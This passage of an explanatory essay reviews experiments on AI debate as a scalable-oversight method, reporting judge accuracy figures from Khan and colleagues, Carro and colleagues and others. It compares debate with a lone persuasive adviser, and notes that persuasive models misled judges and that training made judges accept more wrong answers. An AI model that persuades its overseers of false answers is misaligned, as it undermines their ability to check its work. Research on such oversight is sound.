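The most encouraging evidence that judges reward true answers comes from debates. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories from the same collection of reading tests. Two copies of a language model argued for different answers over three rounds before a judge who couldn't read the story. The models could read and quote it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, a lone adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

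| Judge's accuracy | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | **88%** |
| Language-model judges | 48% | 54% | **76%** |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They measured persuasiveness with the same rating formula LMArena uses, so this step didn't need an answer key. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, probably because that side had better quotations to choose from and could point out what its opponent had left out. The judges in this part of the study were language models, so it is less certain that people would respond the same way.

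Human judges were also good at telling when a debate had led them to the true answer. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

Verified quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the side with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Quotations may also explain why even a lone adviser helped here, while Claude's advice in the quiz did slightly more harm than good on average.

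Later experiments suggest that debate often helps less when no text is hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. The experimenters arranged for about half of them to start with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser made no significant difference. The improvement is real, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance.

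Among language-model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. Carro and colleagues also tried small panels of judges. When all the panel members were of the same kind, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who was alone in having a wrong one.

An opponent also needs to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a second criticise the solution and a weaker third judge whether it was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three out of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better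 than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after receiving the criticism. This explanation is promising, but five combinations are too few to establish it. A single criticism worked about as well as a full debate, so most of the benefit came from having a second opinion.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two sides cooperate instead of competing. They reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check, which raised judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9%. Making claims easy to check may therefore help judges find the truth more than rivalry does.

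### When persuasion helps the judge

The experiments differ in what the judge had to work with:

| | Opponent | What the judge could check | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Yes | Verified quotations | More persuasive models made the judge more accurate |
| Khan and colleagues, lone adviser | No | Verified quotations | More persuasive models made the judge less accurate |
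| Wen and colleagues | No | The passage for 3 minutes, or the program for 10 | The judge accepted more wrong answers after the model's training |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | No | Nothing until after answering | The judge followed true and false advice about equally often |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Yes | Only the two sides' arguments | The judge improved to 57.6% |

Only the first two rows come from a comparison designed to isolate the effect of an opponent. The others also differ in their questions, models and judges. But together the rows suggest that having the text doesn't help judges much if they lack the time to read it, and that an opponent helps most when judges can verify what each side says.

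This gives people who want to reward persuasion their best reply, which is that C beat A and B in the opening example because the test was badly designed. C faced no opponent, and the judge could not check C's claims. Suppose instead that an equally skilled opponent challenges every answer, both sides must quote a reliable source, and the judge is right 88% of the time, as people were in the debates. The judge would then accept 88% of each candidate's right answers and 12% of the wrong ones. On average, B would score about 65 instead of 80, C about 54 instead of 95, and A about 53 instead of 60.

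C loses nearly all the advantage of being persuasive, though C still finishes a point ahead of A, who earns nothing for 40 blank answers. The scores are now close to a count of correct answers, with some noise from the judge's mistakes. A tester who has an answer key could get a more reliable result by using it. The debate is more useful where nobody has a key, but then the tester can't confirm that the judge is right 88% of the time and has to assume so based on tests with other questions.

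The reply also treats truth as the standard for the judge's verdict, so persuasion earns credit only when it helps the judge find the right answer. The original test is still better for the charity that needs a fundraiser, because donors will usually hear C without an opponent.
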